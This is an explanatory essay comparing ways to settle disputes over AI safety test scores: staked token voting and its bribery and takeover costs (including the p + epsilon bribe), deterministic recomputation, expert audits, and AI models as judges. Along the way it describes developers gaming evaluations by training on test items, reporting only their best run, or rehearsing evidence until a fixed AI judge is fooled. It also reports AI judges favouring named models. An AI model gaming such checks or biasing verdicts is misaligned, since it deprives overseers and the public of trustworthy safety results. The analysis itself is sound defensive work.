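By May, UMA's price had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, though nobody has shown how much of this was due to disputed votes. A lower price makes the next attack cheaper and may also drive away voters. In mid-2026, a proposal on UMA's forum would have cut stakers' rewards by about a quarter. One voter replied that the change hardly mattered because their tokens had lost 66% of their value in a year. They also complained that voting was a time-consuming daily task and that they could no longer delegate it to UMA.rocks. If voters like this one unstake, an attacker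 needs fewer tokens to reach 65%.

Accord limits the damage by keeping separate collateral for each pool, but a majority in a small, specialised pool can be very cheap to buy. Schuh puts the cost of a majority at about half the market value of the staked collateral, and warns that the net cost can be far lower because the attacker also collects fees and penalties. If 200 qualified jurors each staked 1,000 units worth 10 cents each, the pool would hold $20,000 and a majority would cost about $10,000.

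To protect a $1 million contract by this measure, the same pool would need more than $2 million in collateral, or over $10,000 from each juror. Many good machine-learning engineers would not lock up that much to earn $5 a case. Higher fees would help, but people who already had money would still find it easier to join.

Schuh also expects a captured pool's collateral to collapse in price while the attacker still holds it. That might happen with a token made for one court. But Accord lets a pool use any token as collateral, including USDC, which is worth about a dollar whatever the jurors decide. An attacker who captured a USDC pool could withdraw the money at full value.

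The public record of stakes gives the customer some protection, because anyone can see how concentrated a pool is before filing a case. It would be less useful when the customer signs the contract, because a dispute might come a year later and the developer could spend that year buying collateral through wallets that looked unrelated.

Kleros could respond to such a takeover with a fork, but after a dispute over a secret AI test, many token holders would not know which side to join.

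## Bribed voters and the price of a false verdict

The developer can pay token holders for their votes instead of owning tokens itself. Premise 5 in the argument for staked voting is that bribing voters costs more than a false verdict is worth, but one kind of bribe costs the developer nothing when it works.

### The p + epsilon attack

Andrew Miller devised this bribe in January 2015, and Buterin published it the same month. Suppose the model fell short of 75%, so the true answer is "no". Each voter earns P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. The developer promises to pay everyone who votes "yes" P + ε, slightly more than the normal reward, but only if "no" wins.

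| | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter chooses "no"** | P | 0 |
| **Voter chooses "yes", no bribe on offer** | 0 | P |
| **Voter chooses "yes", bribe on offer** | P + ε | P |

If P is $5 and ε is $1, a "yes" vote earns $6 when "no" wins and $5 when "yes" wins. A "no" vote earns $5 when "no" wins and nothing when "yes" wins. "Yes" pays better either way, so a voter who cares only about money will vote "yes" even if they are certain the attack will fail. If most voters do the same, "yes" wins and the developer owes them nothing.

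If losing voters also forfeit part of their stake, the developer's promise has to cover that penalty too. A successful attack still costs the developer nothing, but the developer needs more money to make the promise believable.

The attack works only if voters believe the promise and most of them care only about payment. A smart contract can make the promise credible by holding the money and releasing it automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents contracts that bribe the people who maintain a blockchain, and reports that the fees for using these contracts were negligible. Public payments might deter some people from taking a bribe, but cryptography could probably hide the payments.

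### Jurors who refused

An early Kleros pilot, in which jurors decided whether pictures showed "doge", the dog from an internet meme, provides some evidence on the second condition. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and offered jurors bribes to accept them. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that bribe promises written on the pictures won few votes. Other attackers then used smart contracts to offer p + epsilon bribes.

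The dispute over one cat went through five appeals. Jurors in the sixth round knew that no further appeal was possible, so the contract guaranteed their bribe if they voted for the cat and lost. The cat still lost by 98 votes to 24. Across all the rounds with a guaranteed bribe, about a fifth of the 163 votes supported the attacker.

This is encouraging, but the whole pool had only 49 addresses, and most jurors who were offered several bribes either always took them or always refused, so the result depends on the character of a few dozen people. Kleros suggests that early users may have wanted the project to succeed, that the bribe was hard to understand, and that jurors had little reason to trust an attacker's code. An AI assistant could now quickly explain both the bribe and the code. Several jurors also said the bribes were too small, and a developer with $1 million at risk could offer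 far more.

### Defences against the bribe

Buterin considered letting each round of voters decide who deserved a reward in the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round as well. But if voters expected the attacker to buy one distant round outright, they would have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the rounds before it.

Paul Sztorc suggests a simpler idea, which is to require large deposits from voters and make the losing voters forfeit a larger share when the vote is close. The bribe still works in theory, but the attacker has to show they have enough money to cover the deposits.

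Voters could also try to cheat the briber. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% vote for the lie, the truth wins and the 49% collect their bribes. But each of the 51% would earn more by voting for the lie, and if enough of them switch, the lie wins and nobody gets a bribe.

Kleros's appeals are a more practical defence, because Kleros pays jurors in each round according to the final ruling. Suppose a panel of 15 uses Accord's example fee of 5 units and penalty of 200 units. If 14 jurors accept the bribe and a later panel overturns them, the juror who refused collects all 15 fees and 14 penalties, or 2,875 units. To exceed that reward and cover the penalty, the developer must promise each juror more than 3,075 units, and must lock up over 46,000 for this panel alone.

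An attacker can avoid most of this expense by promising to pay only the jurors in the last round, as the attacker with the cat did. Jurors in earlier rounds then have no guarantee and should refuse if they expect the attack to fail on appeal.

### Receipts for a vote

Sealed ballots do not stop this bribe, because voters eventually open them. The developer's contract can then read the public record and pay anyone who voted "yes" and lost.

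A voter can also prove a vote while others are still deciding, by handing over the vote and its secret salt. Schuh calls this a verifiable receipt. Accord might later pay a bounty for reporting leaked votes. That would make early deals depend again on promises that nobody can check, but it would not affect bribes paid after the votes are public.

Lesaege and colleagues plan to let Kleros jurors replace a sealed vote until the deadline, with only the last vote counting. A juror could then sell a receipt for a "yes" vote and switch to "no", which would make early receipts worthless to a briber. However, jurors could still prove their final votes.

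A ballot without receipts would have to prevent voters from proving how they voted, even if they wanted to and even after the case ended. The system could count encrypted votes and publish only the total, which Schuh lists as future work. If a group held the decryption keys, voters would have to trust its members not to open individual ballots.

Payment is a harder problem. Voters who match the verdict earn more than those who don't, so their payments can reveal how they voted, as Lesaege and colleagues point out. Political elections avoid this because they don't pay voters based on how they vote. To keep votes secret, staked voting would have to hide the payments too, or stop paying voters for matching the verdict.

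### The cost of bribing through every appeal

A more conventional briber buys a majority of each panel. Schuh calculates the cost for a court like Kleros by assuming that each bribed juror wants at least the fee and penalty they would give up by losing. With Accord's example values, the fee and penalty add up to 205 units per seat.

| Panel | Seats needed for a majority | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
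| 3 jurors | 2 | 410 |
| 7 jurors | 4 | 820 |
| 15 jurors | 8 | 1,640 |
| 31 jurors | 16 | 3,280 |
| **All four** | **30** | **6,150** |

In general, if the fee is f and the penalty is λ, the cost is 30(f + λ). In the example, the fee is in USDC and the penalty is in the pool's staking token. The total is $6,150 if that token is USDC, but $750 if each token is worth 10 cents.

The formula holds only if the victim appeals every false ruling. If the customer gives up after the first panel, the developer needs to bribe only two jurors, for 410 units. Paying a customer with $1 million at stake to let the appeal deadline pass would cost more. When a model wrongly passes a safety test, the victims may be members of the public who are unaware of the case, so perhaps nobody would appeal.

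Even with every appeal counted, 6,150 is only a rough guide. It can be too low because a juror who refuses the bribe and wins also receives a share of the losing jurors' penalties. If the last panel rejected the false verdict by 16 votes to 15, a false vote would leave a juror almost 400 units worse off than a true one, so a bribe of 205 would not be enough.

The estimated cost of bribery can also be too high. If honest jurors are right only 70% of the time, about 17 of the 56 jurors on the four panels will vote for the false answer without a bribe. The developer would then need to bribe about 13 more, for roughly 2,700 units, if it could tell whom to approach. Jurors who expect the attack to succeed also need no compensation for losses, since they expect to keep their stakes and collect their fees. With a p + epsilon bribe, the developer must have the money available but may never have to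 pay it.

### The attack price of three contracts

Schuh treats the attack price as the limit on what a court can safely decide. It is the cost of buying a majority of the stake or of bribing the voters, whichever is lower. If 200 jurors each stake $1,000 in USDC, buying a majority costs about $100,000, but bribing the voters through all the appeals costs $6,150. The attack price is therefore $6,150, which is just enough to protect a $5,000 contract. A $5 million contract is worth about 800 times the attack price, and a $5 billion contract about 800,000 times.

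The court could raise its fees and penalties to match. The next table shows the minimum amounts it would need, assuming a penalty of ten times the fee and a stake of five times the penalty. The first ratio is the top of the range that Schuh gives, and the second comes from Accord's example.

| Contract | Fee per juror | Penalty | Stake per juror | Fees for all four panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5,000** | $15 | $152 | $758 | $848 |
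| **$5 million** | $15,152 | $151,515 | $757,576 | $848,485 |
| **$5 billion** | $15.2 million | $151.5 million | $757.6 million | $848 million |

With 200 jurors, buying half the stake would cost about 15 times the value of each contract, so the attack price in every row is the cost of bribery. Fees for the full set of panels are 17% of the contract's value, whatever its size. Most cases would end before using every panel, and the first panel costs less than 1%.

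Many engineers could stake $758, but very few could stake the $758,000 required for the $5 million contract, where a mistake would cost them more than $150,000. A juror who was right 90% of the time would lose about $1,500 per case on average, ignoring any share of other jurors' penalties. For the $5 billion contract, a full set of 56 jurors would need about $42 billion in total. Only governments, large investment funds and very large companies, including AI developers and their investors, have that much money. Making bribery expensive enough for premise 5 would therefore leave the court to the people most likely to have an interest in the verdict, which is the problem with premise 4.

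### How much protection UMA's stake gives

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, calculate the stake that must back a vote by dividing the possible gain from a false verdict by the share of votes needed to win. At UMA's 65% threshold, a $5 million contract needs $7.7 million in stakes and a $5 billion contract needs $7.7 billion. The 19.8 million UMA staked around June were worth about $10 million at the May price, enough for the first contract but far too little for the second.

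Liu and colleagues applied this test to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and found that 24 had more money bet on them than all the available UMA stake could protect. The same stake also has to cover every dispute open at once. If voters lied about ten $5 million contracts on the same day, they could gain up to $50 million but lose their tokens only once.

These figures apply only if false voters lose their stake, but UMA takes just 0.1% of a losing voter's stake and nothing from a lying majority. If bribes had to cover only the penalty and the missed reward, bribing the holders of the 12.85 million tokens needed to win would cost about 20,000 UMA, or $10,000.

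UMA relies instead on the fear that a false verdict would ruin the token's price. Lesaege and colleagues argue similarly that a Kleros briber might have to compensate half the token holders for the expected fall in price. If UMA's price fell by 20%, this compensation would raise the bribe to about $1.3 million. But a small holder suffers the same fall whichever way they vote, so they have little reason to demand compensation. Only holders large enough to change the result need to worry about causing the fall. Attacking UMA could therefore cost anywhere from $10,000 to several million dollars, depending on what its largest voters would accept.

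Liu and colleagues propose keeping stakes locked after the payout, so that anyone can report a false verdict to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stakes of those who voted for it. Bribed voters could then win the vote and still lose their stakes, so the briber would have to pay them. The payout would stand, and the customer would get compensation from the seized stakes. The design assumes that each question has a clear answer and that the reviewer always finds it.

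For disputes over AI evaluations, the chance of catching a liar matters as much as the size of the stake. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of markets in which AI agents hire one another, analyse bribes to the evaluators who approve the work. If an attacker who would gain g needs t false votes, and each has a probability q of costing the voter a bond b, the bond must be larger than

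g / (tq).

If a briber stands to gain $5 million and must buy 16 votes, and each bribed voter has a 50% chance of being punished, each voter's bond must exceed $625,000 to deter the bribe. If the evidence can never show that a vote was false, the chance of punishment is zero and no bond is large enough. Sun and colleagues warn that this may happen when the task is subjective.

They also point out that bonds do not make it more expensive to mislead honest voters. For example, voters who believed a misleading selection of logs would support a false verdict without a bribe.

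### What a verdict on an AI model is worth

All these calculations require an upper limit on what an attacker could gain. Liu and colleagues use open interest, the total value of the bets still waiting for a result. They use it because Polymarket's records show it, but no such record exists for an AI evaluation.

Suppose the developer's shares are worth $500 billion, and investors expect a failed safety test to reduce that by 1%. The verdict is worth $5 billion to the shareholders, even if the contract in dispute is for $5,000. A fund with 2% of the shares would have $100 million at stake. A trader with no shares could buy some just before the vote, or bet that the price will fall and bribe the jurors to fail the model. The amount at stake can therefore grow after the court has set its fees.

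Regulators might also use the verdict to decide whether the model can go on sale. Lenders, insurers and other customers could write contracts that depend on the verdict without telling the court. The two parties can state what their own contract is worth, but they may not know how much everyone else stands to gain or lose.

Rival developers would gain from the opposite result and could offer their own bribes. This might make an attack more expensive, but the side that offered more would win. A rival could just as easily pay voters to fail a model that had passed.

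### Stakes in ether

The 2026 proposal *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets* tries to address these problems by having voters stake ether, which has a far greater total value than small tokens such as UMA. Two randomly chosen panels vote at the same time, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Each vote is weighted by the square root of the voter's stake. Losing voters forfeit between 2% and 15% of their stakes, depending on the market's trading volume.

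The proposal assumes 10,000 honest voters with 5 ether each. An attacker would open about 22,400 accounts with one ether in each, at a cost of $52 million. The proposal estimates that in a $10 million market, the attacker would risk losing $8 million to gain $5 million.

A commenter on the forum objected that the $52 million is a deposit, which a successful attacker gets back. Attackers could also open their accounts gradually and wait until they knew they had a majority. If they won, they would collect penalties from the honest voters. The proposer accepted these points and considered sending the penalties to a common treasury instead.

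The $8 million risk also looks too high because it counts accounts that never vote. Three panels of 2,000 have 6,000 seats. Even if the attacker filled every seat with a one-ether account and lost, a 15% penalty would cost them about $2.1 million.

Bribery could be cheaper than opening accounts. The attacker needs a majority on only two panels, which means bribing about 2,000 voters if each panel has 2,000 seats. If each voter staked 5 ether, their penalties would total about $3.5 million at the proposal's price of $2,300 per ether, less than the $5 million gain. A p + epsilon bribe might cost nothing.

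*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) shows that square-root voting can make bribery cheaper when small voters gain influence but do not ask for larger bribes. Ten people with one ether each have as many votes as one person with 100 ether, but together they risk only a tenth as much.

Ether would also keep its value after a false verdict. This protects honest voters' stakes from a price collapse, but unlike Augur's fork, it protects a successful attacker's stake too.

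The penalty depends on the size of the market. A $5,000 AI contract would fall into the lowest band, with a 2% penalty, even if billions of dollars in shares depended on the verdict. The proposer acknowledged that verifying the true amount at stake in outside markets is an open problem.

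## Recomputation, expert review and AI judges compared with a vote

The developer and the customer could settle the 75% dispute without a vote. They could have a program check the calculation, hire a named expert, or let an AI model rule on the evidence.

### Finding the first step that differs

A model produces each answer through a long series of arithmetic operations. If two people run the same model on the same question and get different answers, there must be a first operation at which their results differ. A referee can find that operation, repeat it and see who got it wrong.

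In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) designed such a referee for AI models. Most of them work at Gensyn, which builds tools for checking AI computations. Both sides save hashes of their intermediate results. The referee finds the stretch of work where the hashes first differ and asks for more detailed hashes of that stretch. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes this as a binary search, which needs about 20 comparisons to find one operation among a million.

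The two sides can disagree about that operation in three ways. If they performed different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model. If they started from different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an earlier result that both sides accept. The referee has to run the operation only if they report different outputs from the same input, and this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the whole model.

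Recomputation with a referee needs only one honest party, whereas a staked vote needs honest people to hold most of the voting weight. But if the developer and the customer both cheated, the referee would reject one of them and could accept the other's false result.

### Fixed weights, inputs and arithmetic

Both sides must use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the same inputs and settings, and the same arithmetic. The arithmetic is hard to match because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Chips add numbers in different orders to save time, so even when both sides are honest, rounding differences can build up until the model gives them different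 answers.

When Arun and colleagues fixed the order of the additions on every chip, Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer to answer questions on an Nvidia A100. Since two parties have to run the model, together they use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. The second party may need less time, because it can check a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it word by word, as Gensyn points out. A cryptographic proof that a run was correct needs no second party, but takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run.

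Gensyn has since released software called REE that does this for more than 40 open models. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that each run produces a receipt tying the output to the model, prompt and settings. Anyone with the model can rerun the job and check whether the output matches. According to Gensyn's documentation, REE now handles models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some receipts from older versions of REE can no longer be reproduced, so a contract would have to name the version. Part of REE is also proprietary, so people checking a receipt rely on code they cannot fully inspect.

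Tests in which the model uses outside tools are harder to repeat, because somebody has to record everything the tools return. An exact rerun of AISI's hacking test, for example, would need a recording of every reply that Claude Mythos 5 got from the internet.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small rounding differences instead of removing them. The model's owner first measures how much each operation's result varies between types of chip, and publishes a tolerance. A challenger who gets a result outside the tolerance can start a search for the first operation that exceeds it. A quick check against the largest theoretically possible rounding error may settle the dispute. If it doesn't, a small committee compares that operation with the published tolerance and votes.

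TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Yao and colleagues tried to cheat it by adding errors small enough to pass its checks. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded when only the theoretical limit applied, and none succeeded against the measured tolerances.

TAO's committee is probably the best case for a vote on AI results. Each member can find the answer with little work, and anyone else with the data can check it. Yao and colleagues still have to assume that most members are honest, and somebody with enough money at stake could bribe members. The method suits models with public weights. The developer of a closed model would have to share the necessary data with approved people.

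Even perfect recomputation might not settle the 75% dispute. If the developer and the outside evaluator used different settings, both 78% and 71% could be reproduced exactly. A score from a model that had trained on the test items could also be reproduced exactly. Ortega and colleagues warn that a receipt does not show "whether a benchmark was well designed".

Receipts would not stop a developer from publishing only its best run either. The contract could prevent this by having someone else draw the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices) after the developer has committed to a model.

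### Named experts with private access

An expert can consider whether a test was fair, which recomputation cannot show. METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report, explained their conclusions in writing and signed them. A bad mistake could damage their reputations for years, whereas a UMA voter who is wrong loses 0.1% of their stake.

However, outside experts see only what the developer agrees to show them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. The paper defines four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

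The developer often both chooses and pays the auditor. Other industries typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only five AI developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditing may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers.

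Many of the people qualified to do this work own shares in AI companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members would have to disclose their holdings.

The proposal includes a form of appeal. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record would include its objections where appropriate. Remaining disagreements would go to a further procedure, such as arbitration. This protects the developer, but a customer who thought the audit was too lenient would need a separate right to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme and an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

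The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would turn some of these ideas into law. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The lead assessor would sign each report and certify that the verifier had no conflict of interest. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems.

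The government could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. That would give the public something close to an appeal, although the developer would still choose its own verifier.

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described an Illinois law as the only AI law in the country that required third-party audits. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits there, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit to settle a private dispute over a test score would probably not be covered.

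A developer might find it easier to corrupt one reviewer than a large jury. But a second expert can check the reasons given in a false report, whereas a vote tally includes no reasons to check.

### AI models as judges

An AI model can read long logs in minutes and explain its answer, for far less than an expert would charge. Wen and colleagues tested AI judges by asking five models with web access to settle 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. They asked each model three times and used its majority answer.

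| Model | Markets where it agreed with UMA | Share of the 259 | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 232 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| **Qwen Max** | 231 | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | 228 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| **GPT-4o** | 203 | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| **GPT-4o Search Preview** | 185 | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. In a case like the Ukraine mineral market, a model that correctly answered "no" would have lost a point. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 markets, and it is unclear which was right.

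Some models may also have found reports of the outcome, because only the prompt told them to ignore later news. Wen and colleagues give no score for a judge that always answers "no", which might do well if most disputed markets resolved to "no". Their selection required only one dispute per market. On Polymarket, a first dispute leads to a new proposal instead of a vote, so some of the 259 answers may have come from a second proposal that nobody challenged.

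Newer models might agree with UMA more often, but that wouldn't show they were right. The models were also poor at predicting from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The developer and the customer therefore shouldn't expect models like these to find every sentence in their contract that might lead to a dispute.

### Several models instead of one

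Using several models seems to help only a little. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three read the same search results.

| Method | Share correct |
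|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate, then a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek did alone. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, according to the jury formula. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Human jurors who all read the same misleading logs also tend to make the same mistakes.

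In the debate, each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer. On the 1,170 questions that both methods answered, the weighted vote alone was right on 117, and the debate alone was right on 37. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading the others. People may behave differently, but UMA's voters also read each other's arguments before they vote.

When all three models agreed and were highly confident, they were right 97.87% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, so the models were right only about 70% of the time on the rest. Kota suggests settling the easy cases automatically and sending the others to people.

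Disputes over AI evaluations would probably fall mostly into the harder group. Only ten of Kota's questions were about science and technology, too few to show how well the models handle them. Kota also treats Kalshi's rulings as correct, so these figures share the weakness of the comparison with UMA, though probably to a lesser degree because Kota did not select disputed cases.

### Judges who know whose answer they are grading

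A judge may also favour certain developers. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, seven models graded answers to 58 questions, once with the name of the model that wrote each answer hidden and once with it shown. Showing the name changed some scores. Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B an average of 1.56 points more on nine political questions, and GPT OSS 120B gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 4.27 points more on 15 questions about preferences.

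The samples are very small, and the study compared many pairs of judges and authors. On factual questions, one of 18 pairs showed a statistically significant change, which is about what chance alone would produce. The larger changes on political questions and preferences might be real, but it would take a bigger test to confirm them.

Hiding the names is an easy precaution in any case. The study proposes that judges commit to a sealed score before they learn who wrote the answer. In the 75% dispute, the two sides could remove their names from the evidence, although a judge might still recognise a model from its style.

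### A vote to overturn an AI judge

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes combining an AI judge with a vote. The AI model answers first, and token holders can overturn its answer only with a large majority. The model's weights and prompt are fixed in advance, so nobody can change the first answer by buying tokens or placing bets.

Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share of α to impose a false answer. If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes slightly more than 1 − α. Gensyn measures the system's weakness as the larger of

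(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα.

Each expression multiplies the chance of one of these situations by how easy the attack would be in it. The best threshold, α = 1 − ε, makes the two expressions equal. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, overturning its answer should take 95% of the vote.

At that threshold, anyone with just over 5% of the votes could prevent voters from overturning any mistake the model made. One UMA voter in the Trump–Xi dispute had about 10%. A 5% error rate is also optimistic for disputed questions. If the rate were 30%, as it was on the harder half of Kota's questions, the formula would set the threshold at 70%, not far above UMA's current 65%.

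The developer could also rehearse against a fixed model, trying different ways of presenting its evidence until the model accepted one. Gensyn acknowledges that predictable mistakes make a model easier to attack, and that questions without a factual answer remain unsolved. The company has a commercial interest in AI judges because it runs Delphi, a betting platform where AI models decide the outcomes, as The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reported.

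### Matching the procedure to the dispute

| Dispute | Procedure that fits best | What a staked vote could add |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with the same weights and settings gave different outputs | Recomputation | A ruling on one operation, as in TAO |
| What a public leaderboard showed at a set time | A saved copy of the page | A ruling if the two sides disagree about the copy |
| Whether an evaluator followed the agreed settings | Logs, checked by a named expert | A yes-or-no ruling on a written rule |
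| Whether the developer trained on the test items | An expert with access to the training data | Very little, because voters cannot see the data |
| Whether the test was fair | An expert's written reasons, then arbitration | Little, unless the contract defines fairness |
| What a result means for safety | Several experts who publish their disagreements | A count of opinions |

The 75% contract could combine several of these procedures:

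1. **Before the test**, the contract identifies the model by a hash of its weights. It also names the settings, the software version, the number of runs and a reviewer who is independent of both sides.
2. **The developer and the outside evaluator** run the test with seeds that somebody else draws. If their outputs differ, a referee finds the first operation that differs and repeats it.
3. **If they disagree about how a run was done**, the reviewer examines the private evidence and publishes the relevant facts with reasons. Both sides can respond in writing.
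4. **If they still disagree about what a written rule requires**, either side can put one yes-or-no question to staked voters, who must be able to answer it from public documents.

For example, the reviewer might find that the outside evaluator cut the model's answers off at 4,000 tokens, although the test's official instructions allow 8,000. Voters would then decide whether the run followed those instructions, as the contract requires. They could answer "no" without seeing any test items, and the evaluator would have to run the test again. Voters would also need the option to say that the documents do not settle the question, which would send it to an arbitrator.

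An AI judge could answer first, with the names removed, so that people would vote only if one side paid to challenge its answer.

Even a narrow, simple question can decide a large payment. If the choice of settings determines whether the model reaches 75%, a false vote is worth $1 million to the developer. The contract should therefore use the vote only when the payment is below the attack price, and send larger cases to an arbitrator. Because the documents are public, the contract could also let an arbitrator set aside a verdict that plainly contradicts them.

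An arbitrator could also answer the narrow question, and would give reasons. The vote is more attractive when the two sides can't agree on an arbitrator, or when the contract is too small to justify hiring one. A first panel in Accord's example costs about $20, which would be reasonable for a $5,000 dispute.
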